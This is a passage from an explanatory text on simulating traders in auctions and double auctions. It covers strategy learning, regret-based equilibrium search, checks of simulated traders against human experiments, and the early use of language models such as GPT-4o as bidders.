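The computing is affordable for simple traders. Five versions each of the rule, mix, parameters, timing and code would give 3,125 combinations, and running each one 1,000 times would take about 3.1 million sessions. At Snashall and Cliff's estimate of a few hundredths of a cent per session, that would cost around a thousand dollars. Writing five independent programs would cost far more, so most researchers will have to settle for two.

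A conclusion that survives all this may still be wrong if every version shares the same false assumption, as the truthful bidders and their shaded variants did. Readers can look for such assumptions only if they know exactly what the traders did. The researcher should publish the code, the random seeds, and both the averages and the variation between runs. The researcher should also describe the model completely in words, because readers cannot tell from code alone which features were intended and which are mistakes. Ecologists developed a standard format for such descriptions, called Overview, Design concepts and Details. Ratliff-Crain and his co-authors used it to set out every choice in their version, including the ones they had to guess.

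## Letting simulated traders choose or learn their strategies

A designer who fixes the proportion of traders who wait also determines how much surplus the market loses. If traders can switch strategies, most such proportions cannot last.

In the earlier example, where traders meet in pairs to divide 20, let x be the share who wait. A waiting trader earns 14 − 14x on average and an active one earns 10 − 4x. Waiting earns more when x is 0.1 and less when x is 0.7. The two strategies earn the same only when x is 0.4, so that is the only share at which nobody wishes to switch. Everyone then earns 8.4 on average, and the market loses 16 per cent of the surplus.

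A simulation can reach an equilibrium in several ways. Each trader can use past results to choose from a menu of strategies. The simulation can imitate evolution, so that strategies with higher profits spread. Traders can learn by trying different prices and repeating the profitable ones. Or the researcher can skip the adjustment and compute the equilibrium directly.

In the usual model of evolution by profit, called replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In the example, x changes at the rate

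x(1 − x)(4 − 10x),

which is positive below 0.4 and negative above it. The rate is also zero when nobody waits, because there is no waiting trader to copy. That is not an equilibrium, since a newcomer who waited would earn 14 while the others earned 10. Evolutionary simulations therefore often add random mutations, which introduce strategies that nobody is using.

### Choosing from a menu of three

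Posada and López-Paredes gave ten buyers and ten sellers a menu of three published strategies: ZIP, Kaplan's waiting rule, and a strategy called GD after its inventors. In GD, a trader estimates how likely each price is to succeed and picks the one with the highest expected gain. Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, estimated the chance that somebody will accept an ask of a as

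accepted orders at a or more / (accepted orders at a or more + rejected asks at a or less).

A seller estimates the chance that an ask will be accepted by assuming that a buyer who paid 70 would also have paid 65, and that buyers who refused 65 would also have refused 70. Suppose the seller remembers trades at 60, 65 and 70, and rejected asks of 70, 75 and 80. The estimated chance is 1 for an ask of 65, one half for 70 and zero for 75. A seller with a cost of 50 asks 65, because a sure gain of 15 is better than an even chance of gaining 20. A seller with a cost of 64 asks 70, because an even chance of gaining 6 is better than a sure gain of 1.

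GD traders need no beliefs about other traders' values or strategies, but the designer decides how many past trades they remember and how quickly they act. Gjerstad and Dickhaut also had to add some randomness, because when traders always named the best price according to a curve drawn through past prices, they tried too few new prices and the market was unstable. In the final version, each trader picks at random from a small range around the best past price. Posada and López-Paredes used a later version of the formula, which counts every bid of *a* or more, accepted or not.

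They first simulated the market with fixed strategies. With 20 traders and three strategies, there are 231 possible mixes. Efficiency was near 100 per cent when most traders used ZIP or GD, and fell towards zero as Kaplan's rule replaced those strategies. Prices converged whenever fewer than half the traders used Kaplan's rule. With half or more, they converged only if equal numbers of buyers and sellers used it.

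Posada and López-Paredes then let traders switch strategies between periods, using one of two rules. Under imitation, a trader with below-average profit might copy the strategy that had earned the most on average, and was more likely to do so the further its profit fell short. Under take-the-best, traders used only their own results and past prices. A trader whose profit had fallen worked out what the other strategies would have earned and switched if one looked better. A trader who had earned nothing picked a strategy at random.

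The table shows Smith's coefficient of convergence, the typical distance of prices from equilibrium, in per cent. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Market | Switching rule | Period 1 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric supply and demand | Own experience | 22.8 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Symmetric supply and demand | Imitation | 23.0 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| All buyers' values at the equilibrium price | Own experience | 23.0 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
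| All buyers' values at the equilibrium price | Imitation | 23.2 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| All sellers' costs at the equilibrium price | Own experience | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| All sellers' costs at the equilibrium price | Imitation | 1.0 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

Imitation did worse because Kaplan traders earned more than the others in every mix, so others went on copying them even as everyone's profits shrank. Trading fell, and some markets collapsed. In the pair example, imitators would settle at 40 per cent of traders waiting, because beyond that point waiting no longer earns more than not waiting.

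Posada and López-Paredes conclude that individual learning works better than social learning in this auction. Their comparison does not isolate that difference, because only traders who learn from their own experience pick a strategy at random after earning nothing. With three strategies available, a Kaplan trader who fails to trade then has a two-in-three chance of switching. Imitators might also have kept the market going if they had followed the same rule. The experiment still shows that letting traders choose does not guarantee a sensible outcome, since two plausible ways of choosing among the same strategies led to different markets.

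### Learning which margin pays

Traders can also learn without a menu of complete strategies. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev designed a widely used learning rule to resemble the way people learn in games. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons, in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition*, applied it to a call market. Each trader has a list of k possible profit margins and gives each a weight q. After using one margin and earning a profit of π, the trader updates the weights:

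- for the margin used, new q = (1 − ρ)q + (1 − η)π;
- for every other margin, new q = (1 − ρ)q + ηπ/(k − 1).

ρ sets how fast the trader forgets, and η sets how much it experiments. The chance of choosing a margin next time is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose there are three margins with weights of 10 each, ρ is 0.1 and η is 0.2. If the trader chooses the first margin and earns 6, its weight becomes 9 + 4.8 = 13.8, and the other two become 9.6. The chance of choosing the first margin rises from 33 to 42 per cent.

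The designer chooses ρ, η, the starting weights and the list of margins. Early profits hardly change the probabilities if the starting weights are high, but if they are low, a lucky first trade can dominate a trader's choices for some time. Running the simulation until the traders settle shows what behavior one learning rule produces, but not whether any of them could have earned more by bidding differently.

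### Searching for a mix that nobody would leave

Regret measures how much a trader could have gained by bidding differently. Let uᵢ be trader i's average payoff, sᵢ that trader's strategy and s₋ᵢ the strategies of all the others. Trader i's regret is

εᵢ = max uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where the maximum is over every strategy s′ that the trader could use instead. The regret of a mix is the largest regret of any trader in it. In an equilibrium it is zero.

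Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method that uses simulation to find mixes with low regret. Researchers have used it to explain, among other things, why a 2003 tournament of trading programs was prone to ruinous price cutting. In the pair example, it works as follows:

1. List some strategies, here waiting and being active.
2. Simulate the market with different mixes of them.
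3. Estimate the average payoff to each strategy in each mix.
4. Search for a mix with low regret. If every trader waits with probability 0.1, the average payoff is 9.9, and a trader who always waited would get 12.6, so regret is 2.7. At a probability of 0.7 it is 2.1, and at 0.4 it is zero.
5. Look for a new strategy that would do better against that mix, and add it to the list.
6. Repeat until the search finds no strategy that does better.

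For the fifth step, suppose somebody proposes a late trader, who waits for half the period and then becomes active. Late traders earn 14 against an active trader, 6 against one who waits to the end and 10 against each other. Against a mix of 40 per cent waiting and 60 per cent active traders, a late trader earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 14 = 10.8. Traders earned 8.4 in the old equilibrium, so its regret is now 2.4. In the new equilibrium, 40 per cent wait to the end, 60 per cent trade late, and nobody is active from the start. The market still loses 16 per cent of the surplus, so that conclusion holds after the new strategy is added, but any conclusion about early bidding does not.

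To compare two sets of rules, the researcher searches for an equilibrium under each and then compares the outcomes. Wah and colleagues did this for markets with and without a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell.

This procedure can correct the earlier mistake about first-price and second-price auctions. Suppose two bidders with values of up to 100 can bid either their full value or half of it. Under the first-price rule, bidding the full value earns nothing, so both bid half. Under the second-price rule, bidding the full value earns more on average whichever strategy the rival uses, so both bid their full value. Revenue then averages 33.3 under both rules, as theory predicts.

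If the list instead contains full value and 80 per cent of value, first-price bidders choose 80 per cent, and first-price revenue is 53.3. Regret is zero within this list, but a bidder who switched to half of value would raise their average profit from 6.7 to 10.4. The search cannot find this improvement because it compares only the strategies that somebody has put on the list.

Large markets have too many possible mixes of strategies to simulate them all. Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describes a shortcut that reduces the number of mixes from more than 52 million to 7,150 for a market with 25 traders and ten strategies. To estimate one trader's payoff, the researcher divides the other 24 into four groups of six and simulates only the mixes in which each group's members all use the same strategy. If payoffs are very different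 in the mixes left out, the search may report an equilibrium that the full market does not have.

### One more strategy on the list

Phelps and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a call market with 12 traders. The strategies were truthful bidding, GD, and Roth and Erev's learning rule. They simulated each mix of strategies 10,000 times and used replicator dynamics to see where different starting mixes would lead.

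They found two equilibria. Of the starting mixes of strategies, 94 per cent led to the one in which everyone used GD. The other 6 per cent led to one in which 88 per cent of traders bid truthfully and 12 per cent used the learning rule. The obvious prediction was that all traders would end up using GD.

An error of a few per cent in the estimated payoffs could change this prediction. When Phelps and colleagues raised the learning rule's payoffs by 5 per cent and cut those of the other two strategies by 2.5 per cent each, about 61 per cent of starting mixes led to a market in which everyone used the learning rule.

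They next used a genetic algorithm to look for a better learning strategy, scoring each candidate by how much of the market it would eventually win. The search took about 1,800 hours of computing and found a simple learner that chose among six small margins. When traders could also use this strategy, 97 per cent of starting mixes of strategies led to a market in which about two-thirds of traders used it and one-third bid truthfully. The other 3 per cent led to GD. Phelps and colleagues acknowledge that another search might overturn this equilibrium too.

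### Trying to beat a supposed equilibrium

Wright tested equilibria from an earlier version of the market-maker study by training a program to beat them. The program replaced one of the 25 ordinary traders, while the others kept their simple equilibrium strategies, which combined a randomly chosen gain with the greedy rule described earlier. The program could adjust its order to the time left and to what it could gain by trading immediately. Over 100,000 practice runs, it learned to favour the orders that had earned the most.

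As in the model of split exchanges, traders arrive at random times, and a coin toss decides whether each may buy or sell on that visit. The table shows average payoffs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where Wright gives them.

| Expected visits per trader | Supposed equilibrium | Learner under the same rules | Learner free to choose buying or selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 117.9 |
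| 2 | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 385.1 |
| 5 | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 561.2 |

Under the same rules, the learner found no significant improvement over the equilibria. To check that it could find one, Wright also trained it against arbitrary mixes of strategies, where it raised payoffs by 9 to 20 per cent. Its failure to beat the equilibria is therefore some evidence that their regret was low, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include an improvement of about 10 per cent in the market with two visits.

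Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, later found strategies that did beat such equilibria, though only by a little, and that the earlier search had missed. The improved learners considered how good the current bid and ask were and how likely a trade was. With settings suited to the market, the simple traders still earned nearly as much as the learners, so Wright and Wellman generally support using simple traders.

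In the last column of the table, the learner may choose between buying and selling, which Wright points out gives it an unfair advantage over traders whose role is set by a coin toss. This is a good reason not to count its extra profit as regret under the model's rules. But traders on a real exchange can choose whether to buy or sell, so they could use the option that nearly doubled the learner's payoff in the first market. An equilibrium of the simulated market may therefore not be an equilibrium of the market it represents.

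### Computing equilibrium bids

A designer doesn't need to list complete strategies if a computer can adjust the bids. Suppose two first-price bidders with values of up to 100 both bid 80 per cent of their values. If one bids 79 per cent instead, its average profit rises from 6.67 to 6.91. Each bidder therefore lowers its percentage a little and repeats the calculation. If they start below 50 per cent, the same procedure raises their bids. In both cases, the bids settle at half of value, which is the equilibrium.

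A single percentage works because the equilibrium bid in this example is a fixed share of value. In general the share may change with the value, and in a combinatorial auction, where people bid on packages of goods, a strategy has to produce many bids at once. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) represents each strategy as a neural network that turns a bidder's values into bids. Copies of the networks bid against one another, and training adjusts their internal numbers to raise their average profit.

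The adjustment is hard because the slope of the profit at a given bid is a poor guide. In a single auction, a tiny change in a losing bid usually has no effect, but at one point it turns a loss into a win. The algorithm therefore changes the network slightly at random, averages profits over many simulated auctions, and adjusts the network in the direction that seems to increase profit. Heidekrüger and colleagues found that this converged quickly to approximate equilibria in a wide variety of auctions, although methods of this kind can fail to converge.

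Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, studied why the method works so well in first-price auctions. The usual theorem implies only that the play of learners whose average regret falls to zero approaches a set of outcomes in which nobody could gain by committing in advance to a fixed bid for each value. For some distributions of values, this set remains large and includes outcomes far from the equilibrium, however finely the computer divides the range of possible bids.

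Bürgermeister and colleagues defined a narrower set by considering only the kinds of change that such learners can make. In many of their examples, this set shrank towards the single equilibrium as the permitted bids became closer together. This helps explain the successful results, but there is still no full proof of convergence. They also note that restricting bids to a grid changes the game, so a coarse grid can create equilibria that the original auction does not have.

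For some auctions, theory can show what form the strategies must take. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* concerns bidders who want several goods sold in separate, simultaneous auctions, such as a flight and a hotel room that are useless without each other. If values are private and independent, a bidder needs to know only how likely each combination of highest rival bids is. In every equilibrium, therefore, bidders respond optimally to price predictions, and their bids produce the predicted prices. A researcher can start with a guess, simulate the resulting bids, use the simulated prices as the next prediction, and repeat until the predicted and simulated prices agree.

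The paper also gives an upper limit on the regret that remains when the predictions are slightly wrong. Let δ be the largest error in the chances of winning the various sets of goods, κ the largest error in the predicted price distribution, V the highest possible value and B the most a bidder could have to pay. If every bidder responds optimally to their own prediction, regret is at most 2δV + 4κB. With errors of 1 per cent and V and B both equal to 100, the limit is 6. Actual regret may be much smaller, but a search through a list of strategies cannot offer even this loose guarantee.

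### What low regret can rule out

Even when traders learn, the designer still chooses settings such as the learning parameters in Phelps and colleagues' market and the information that Wright's learner could use. These choices can be as arbitrary as the choice of a fixed bid, and an unsuitable learning rule is harder to notice than an unsuitable bid.

Several equilibria may also exist. Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, point out that players then cannot know which one the others will choose unless something coordinates them. Suppose one buyer's value for a good and one seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 50 if their value is at least 50 and 0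 otherwise, and the seller asks 50 if their cost is at most 50 and 100 otherwise.

When a buyer and a seller both use a price of 50, neither can gain by changing. A buyer who bids less loses the trade, and one who bids more only raises the price. The same is true if both use 20, or any other price between 0 and 100. Regret is zero at both 50 and 20, but efficiency is 75 per cent at 50 and 48 per cent at 20. According to *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023), neural networks have found equilibria in two-sided markets that have infinitely many. Finding one of them does not show that traders would choose it, so a researcher should at least restart the search from many points.

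People may not play any of the equilibria, because they may not find a profitable change of strategy or may not think it worth the trouble. Departing from equilibrium can cost very little, as it did for the MBA students whose bids Bajari and Hortacsu analysed.

Defenders of the method can justify it without claiming that people play an equilibrium exactly. Wellman and colleagues argue that simulation alone is "too flexible", because for almost any outcome, some set of trader behaviours will produce it. Requiring low regret removes the behaviours that a trader would have the strongest reason to abandon. This is a good argument for checking regret, even when the designer wrote every strategy by hand. But the remaining outcomes can still differ greatly.

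Suppose two bidders with values of up to 100 compete in a first-price auction, and both bid the same percentage of their value. A researcher accepts any percentage at which neither bidder could raise their average profit by more than 5 per cent by switching to any other strategy. This check excludes bidding full value or 80 per cent of it, but allows every percentage from about 37.5 to 61, which gives average revenue from 25 to 41. A second-price auction with truthful bidders raises 33.3 on average. The check therefore removes the false finding, produced by full-value bidding, that the first-price rule raises twice as much, but it does not settle which rule raises more.

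## Checking simulated traders against human traders

A trader has little reason to abandon a low-regret strategy, but people may still trade differently. Researchers who want simulated traders to stand in for people can compare the market results each group produces, such as the average price, the number of trades and efficiency. They can also compare individual decisions by giving the program the value and order book that a person had and checking whether it makes the same bid, accepts the same ask or waits when the person did.

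Matching totals is weak evidence, because very different rules can produce the same ones. For example, when the market of eight runs as a call market, truthful bidding gives a price of 67.5, three trades and full efficiency. If the six traders who made those trades have learned the usual price and all name 67.5 instead, the price, number of trades and efficiency are the same.

If buyers paid their bids, sellers received their asks and the market maker kept the difference, truthful traders would give the market maker the entire surplus of 120, while traders who named 67.5 would keep all of it. A researcher who had checked only totals could not tell which group to simulate, but could tell from the highest-value buyer's bid, which would be 100 in the truthful group and 67.5 in the other.

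### Learning from a pool of bids

The economists Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard developed individual evolutionary learning for games with too many choices to try them all. Each simulated trader keeps a pool of candidate bids, scores them by the profit they would have made, and copies the better ones, without imitating other traders.

The scoring depends on the market. Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Information in a Continuous Double Auction*, studied a market in which everyone submits one order before each round, so a trader can work out what each candidate would have earned in the previous round. In an ordinary continuous double auction, traders score their candidates against the current order book. A buyer with value V who sees a standing ask of A gives a bid b the score

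V − A if A < b ≤ V, and 0 otherwise.

The buyer then revises the pool and chooses a bid:

1. It replaces each candidate with a new one with a small probability, usually 3.3 per cent.
2. It fills a new pool by repeatedly drawing two candidates and copying the one with the higher score.
3. It picks a bid from the new pool with a probability proportional to the bid's score. If all the scores are zero, it picks one at random.

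Suppose a buyer with value 100 has 100 candidate bids spread evenly from 0 to 100 and sees an ask of 75. The 25 bids above 75 score 25 each, and the rest score zero. Ignoring the random replacements, a zero-scoring bid fills a place in the new pool only if both draws score zero, which happens 0.75² = 56 per cent of the time. The share of profitable bids therefore rises from 25 to 44 per cent, and another revision would raise it to 68 per cent. The buyer picks bids in proportion to their scores, so it chooses a profitable one and pays 75.

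*Individual evolutionary learning and zero-intelligence in the continuous double auction* (Arifovic, Donmez and colleagues, 2022) compared this model with constrained random bidders on two sets of data: 2,090 observations from classroom markets on MobLab and 25 from controlled experiments with paid subjects at Simon Fraser University. In the paid markets, the model matched the distribution of efficiency better than the random bidders did, but average prices slightly worse.

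Fitting the classroom data required a mixture of 70 per cent learners and 30 per cent traders who named random prices from 0 to 250. Some careless traders are plausible, since students in these markets often traded at a loss. But the totals might have looked much the same if every student had traded at random 30 per cent of the time, so the fit does not show that 30 per cent of the students always did. A designer also could not have known the right share of random traders for a new market in advance, and that share was zero for the paid subjects.

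### A revised learner and a second market

The learner's main fault is that it accepts poor prices too readily. Suppose a buyer with value 100 sees an ask of 75. The learner almost always accepts it, and would probably accept an ask of 95 too. A constrained random buyer who can bid as little as zero accepts the ask of 75 25 per cent of the time, and a person who had just seen trades at 66 and 70 might well wait for a better price.

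Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues (2023), in *IEL-CDA Model*, made two changes. First, a buyer now gives a score of zero to any bid above the highest of the last two prices. After trades at 66 and 70, an ask of 75 no longer tempts the buyer with value 100, but an ask of 68 does. Sellers follow the mirror image of this rule. Second, traders who expect to gain more are more likely to act next. If Sᵢ is trader i's expected gain, the chance that trader i acts next is

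Sᵢ / (sum of all active traders' S).

For example, if only two buyers see a profitable trade, with expected gains of 40 and 10, the buyer expecting 40 acts next 80 per cent of the time. In the earlier version, every trader was equally likely to act next, even though people with more to gain tend to make offers sooner.

Giving eager traders priority raises efficiency by helping the right traders to trade. Having traders remember prices lowers it, because they become cautious and miss some worthwhile trades. In one market, simulated efficiency was 92 per cent with priority alone and 68 per cent with both changes, compared with 70 per cent among human traders.

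Anufriev and colleagues tested the revised model on two markets at Simon Fraser University, each with five buyers and five sellers. Each person could trade up to three units in the first market, which supplied the earlier laboratory data, and one unit in the second, which was new. Before each round, the experimenters shifted all the values and costs by a random amount and reshuffled them among the traders, so that every round would feel like the first. The last two columns of the table show the largest gap between the simulated and human distributions, in percentage points.

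| Market and traders | Efficiency, % | Average price, cents | Trades | Largest gap, efficiency | Largest gap, price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units: people | 70.2 | 106.2 | 7.7 | – | – |
| Three units: random bidders | 40.4 | 109.0 | 3.5 | 86 | 11 |
| Three units: first learner | 76.0 | 105.0 | 8.1 | 37 | 34 |
| Three units: revised learner | 67.8 | 106.6 | 6.8 | 18 | 21 |
| One unit: people | 81.0 | 65.0 | 3.4 | – | – |
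| One unit: random bidders | 50.4 | 67.0 | 2.0 | 67 | 21 |
| One unit: first learner | 86.3 | 65.8 | 3.9 | 26 | 13 |
| One unit: revised learner | 85.5 | 65.8 | 3.7 | 18 | 8 |

Random bidders did far worse here than in Gode and Sunder's markets because they need many attempts to complete the less valuable trades, and the simulations allowed only about as many orders as people had made, 40 a round in the first market and 24 in the second. But in the three-unit market, random bidders' prices were closer to people's than the revised learner's were, so the ranking of the models depends on which measure the researcher cares about.

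The revised learner passed every test in both markets, but the tests were lenient. Each market had only about two dozen usable rounds, so the tests reject a model at the 5 per cent level only if the largest gap exceeds about 27 points. The rounds were also not fully independent, because each market had only three groups of ten people, each of which traded for ten rounds.

The new one-unit market was also a limited test of the model's memory. Anufriev and colleagues took the other settings from earlier applications and fitted only the number of past prices that traders remember. A memory of two prices fit the three-unit market best and passed in the one-unit market. But people usually made only three or four trades in the one-unit market, and any memory of at least one price passed there. Both markets used the same trading rules, so the results don't show whether the model would match people's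 behavior under a new rule.

Even where the simulation matched the efficiency of human traders, the causes of lost surplus could differ. In the one-unit market, trades involving traders who should not have traded caused 29 per cent of the lost surplus among people and 58 per cent in the revised simulation. A reform that prevented such trades would therefore appear more useful in the simulation than it would be among people.

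Anufriev and colleagues compared totals and the order in which people traded, but not individual bids. A different program, the original GD, produced prices and efficiency that resembled those of human markets, but Gjerstad (2006), in *The Competitive Market Paradox*, found a fault by checking who had named the price of each trade. Accepted asks averaged 0.45 units more than accepted bids among people, but 2.29 units less among traders using the program. People often start with low bids and raise them gradually, whereas the program bid as though each chance to trade were its last. Gjerstad made the program less aggressive and slowed its bids once they reached recent prices, which reduced the difference to 0.27 units.

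### When traders must infer what an asset is worth

A simulation can also agree with human markets because both fail at the same task. Chan, LeBaron and colleagues (1999), in *Agent-Based Models of Financial Markets*, simulated 20 traders in a market for a single asset and compared the results with published findings from human experiments. At the end of each period, the asset paid a dividend that depended on which of three equally likely states had occurred. Some traders knew in advance which state would occur, or one state that would not.

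The programs learned to infer the dividend from prices. For each possible state, a program kept a record of the average of the last ten prices, and combined this with its private information using Bayes' rule:

P(state | price) = P(price | state) × P(state) / (sum of the same product over all states).

Suppose the dividend can be 0, 1 or 2, and a trader knows it is not 0. If the trader saw the current average price in 10 per cent of past observations when the dividend was 1 and in 30 per cent when it was 2, the chance of a dividend of 2 is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75 per cent. The trader therefore expects a dividend of 1.75 and buys at prices below 1.75.

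In some of the markets, the asset paid different dividends to different traders. One group received 0, 1 and 3 in the three states, and the other received 2, 0 and 1. The equilibrium price in each state was the higher of the two dividends, because the traders who valued the asset more would compete for it.

| What traders knew | Dividends | People, in earlier experiments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
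| Some knew the state | Same for everyone | Prices reached equilibrium | Prices approached equilibrium |
| Each knew one state that would not occur | Same for everyone | Prices reached equilibrium | Prices approached equilibrium |
| Some knew the state | Different | Prices reached equilibrium | Prices did not reach equilibrium |
| Each knew one state that would not occur | Different | Prices did not reach equilibrium | Prices did not reach equilibrium |

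The third row contains the clear contradiction. In Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder's 1982 experiments, people without inside information learned to infer the equilibrium price after a few periods. The programs had no information that dividends might differ between traders, and two of the three states produced such similar prices that the programs could not distinguish them.

The last row counts as agreement, but it is weak evidence that people and programs reason alike, because the programs had also failed an easier task that people could do. Later experiments with people found that telling everyone about the different dividends could make the harder task possible. Chan and colleagues' programs could not use that information.

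When the programs had four times as much cash, almost all the shares went to the traders who valued them most, but buyers and sellers still named prices far apart. A researcher who measured only efficiency would have missed this gap. Chan and colleagues considered the differences from human markets as important as the similarities, and suggested more sophisticated learning as one possible remedy.

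### People and programs in the same market

Earlier markets made up entirely of people or entirely of programs had come close to full efficiency and equilibrium prices, but neither group had to respond to the other. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiments in which people traded with programs, which used versions of ZIP and GD. In these mixed markets, prices stayed far from equilibrium and the programs earned more than the people.

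*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011), a review for the UK government, reports that across the six experiments people earned on average 87.6 per cent of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, while the programs earned 102.6 per cent. A bank would welcome this gap, but it means the programs did not match the people they were supposed to represent in research, a problem that was hidden when the two traded in separate markets. Only one of the six experiments used slow programs, so the results cannot show how much of the advantage came from speed.

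Gjerstad designed an experiment to isolate the effect of pace. Traders using the modified GD program waited a random time before each order, and Gjerstad made some of them more patient than others. In the original timing rule, the average wait is

β(1 − 0.95t/T) / S,

where S is the trader's expected gain, t is the time elapsed and T is the length of the period, here 180 seconds. A patient trader has a β of 400 and an impatient one 250. At the start of a period, a trader who expects to gain 20 therefore waits 20 seconds on average if patient and 12.5 if impatient.

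Efficiency averaged 99.5 per cent across 58 sessions, of which five had only people, 23 had both people and programs, and 30 had only programs. The side that waited longer still earned more, because the other side conceded more often. In Gjerstad's market, a price three units below equilibrium would reduce total surplus by only 0.3 per cent but give buyers 40 per cent more than sellers. According to the estimates, replacing impatient program sellers with patient ones raised sellers' earnings relative to buyers' by about a third.

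The mixed sessions also showed a difference between human buyers and sellers. Impatient program buyers performed about as well as human buyers, but impatient program sellers outperformed human sellers, even though the program followed equivalent rules on both sides. Gjerstad had no clear explanation for the human sellers' weaker performance.

In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) found that faster programs could also do much worse than people. They recruited 746 students at Wuhan University for markets with six buyers and one, two or six sellers. The programs used ZIP, with fast ones able to act about once a second and slow ones about once every five seconds. The table shows sellers' share of the surplus when every trader on one side was a program.

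| Sellers | Everyone human | Slow program sellers | Fast program sellers | Slow program buyers | Fast program buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 48.7% | 43.5% | 14.3% | 45.1% | 78.9% |
| Two | 61.2% | 62.3% | 25.0% | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| One | 76.2% | 86.0% | 33.3% | 81.3% | 97.0% |

Efficiency in these markets was between 94 and 99 per cent, so it barely reflected the large differences in who earned the surplus. Fast programs conceded too quickly, which benefited the people trading against them. A lone human seller did best against fast program buyers, taking almost the whole surplus.

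Peng and colleagues also ran competitive markets with three people and three programs on each side, pairing each person with a program that had the same values or costs. Fast program buyers earned more than their human counterparts, but fast program sellers earned less, which only partly reproduces the result of Das and colleagues. Besides being faster, the fast programs adjusted to orders that nobody accepted, while the slow ones did not. ZIP sellers lower their margins when asks fail, so this adjustment, rather than speed, may explain some of the fast sellers' lower earnings. Giving both versions the same information would separate the two effects.

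These results suggest why a market of identical programs can seem to work well even if the programs are too impatient. Suppose each concession by a seller lowers the price by 1 and each concession by a buyer raises it by 1. If both sides make ten concessions, the price doesn't change. If people replace the buyers and make only four concessions while the sellers still make ten, the price falls by 6. The sellers are equally impatient in both cases, but in the first the buyers' impatience cancels the effect on the price.

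People may also change their behaviour when they know programs are present. De Luca and colleagues describe 18 sessions in which Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt used programs with a simple arbitrage strategy. Efficiency was higher than in all-human markets when people knew about the programs, and lower when they did not. A rule fitted to people trading only with people may therefore predict poorly how they trade in a mixed market.

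### Fit on one market, test on another

A better test of a simulated trader is to fit it to one set of markets, fix its settings, and then use it to predict behaviour in markets with different rules. The markets run by Ikica and co-authors would suit this test because they used several price rules. A researcher could fit the learner where the earlier order sets the price, then test it where buyers pay what they bid. Under the first rule, bids of 80 and 90 against an earlier ask of 75 earn the same profit, because the buyer pays 75 either way. Under the second, a buyer who values the good at 100 would gain 20 by bidding 80 and 10 by bidding 90, so the learner should move towards lower bids without any new instructions. The test would show whether people also lower their bids, and by how much.

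The researcher should report individual decisions as well as totals. One way is to show the program each order book that a person saw and record the probability it gave to what the person did. Suppose that people in a certain position accept the standing ask 40 per cent of the time. A program that predicts acceptance with probability p gives their actual choices a geometric average probability of

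p⁰·⁴ × (1 − p)⁰·⁶.

This is 51 per cent if p is 0.4, 48 per cent if p is 0.25, and 6 per cent if p is 0.99. The measure heavily penalises a program that predicts acceptance with near certainty, as the first learner often did.

A good score on individual decisions is not enough either. If a trader acts at only one moment in 50, a program that always waits predicts 98 per cent of the moments correctly, but a market full of such programs makes no trades. Small errors can also build up, because each mistaken order changes what the next trader sees. The researcher therefore has to run the whole market and compare its distributions of prices, trades, efficiency and individual profits with those from human markets.

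If the program fails in the test markets and the researcher changes it to match them, those markets become part of the data used for fitting, and the next version needs new test markets. Anufriev and colleagues revised their learner after it failed to match prices in the three-unit market, so its later success there is weaker evidence than its success in the new one-unit market.

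## Using language models in place of human traders

A designer has to write a learning rule for a simulated trader and choose the rule's settings. A large language model such as GPT-4o, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can trade without either. The researcher writes a prompt that explains the auction's rules, gives the trader's private value and asks for the bid that maximises profit. The model replies with a number, and ordinary software works out who wins and what they pay. To study a different auction, the researcher rewrites a paragraph of the prompt.

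Trials with language models are also cheaper than trials with people. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for under $400. They estimate that a comparable human study would cost about $15,000.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what strategy the model follows. The strategy comes from the training data and the prompt, so researchers can't read it from the code, as they can with ZIP, or assume that people would bid the same way. It also may not respond to the auction's rules. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had groups of three GPT-4o bidders compete under three payment rules. In equilibrium, bidders should bid two-thirds of their value when the winner pays the highest bid, their full value when the winner pays the second-highest,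 and twice their value when the winner pays the third-highest. GPT-4o bid an average of 82, 88 and 88 per cent of value, respectively. Because its bids changed so little with the payment rule, it behaved much like an exogenous strategy, although no designer had written it.

### The designer still writes the prompt

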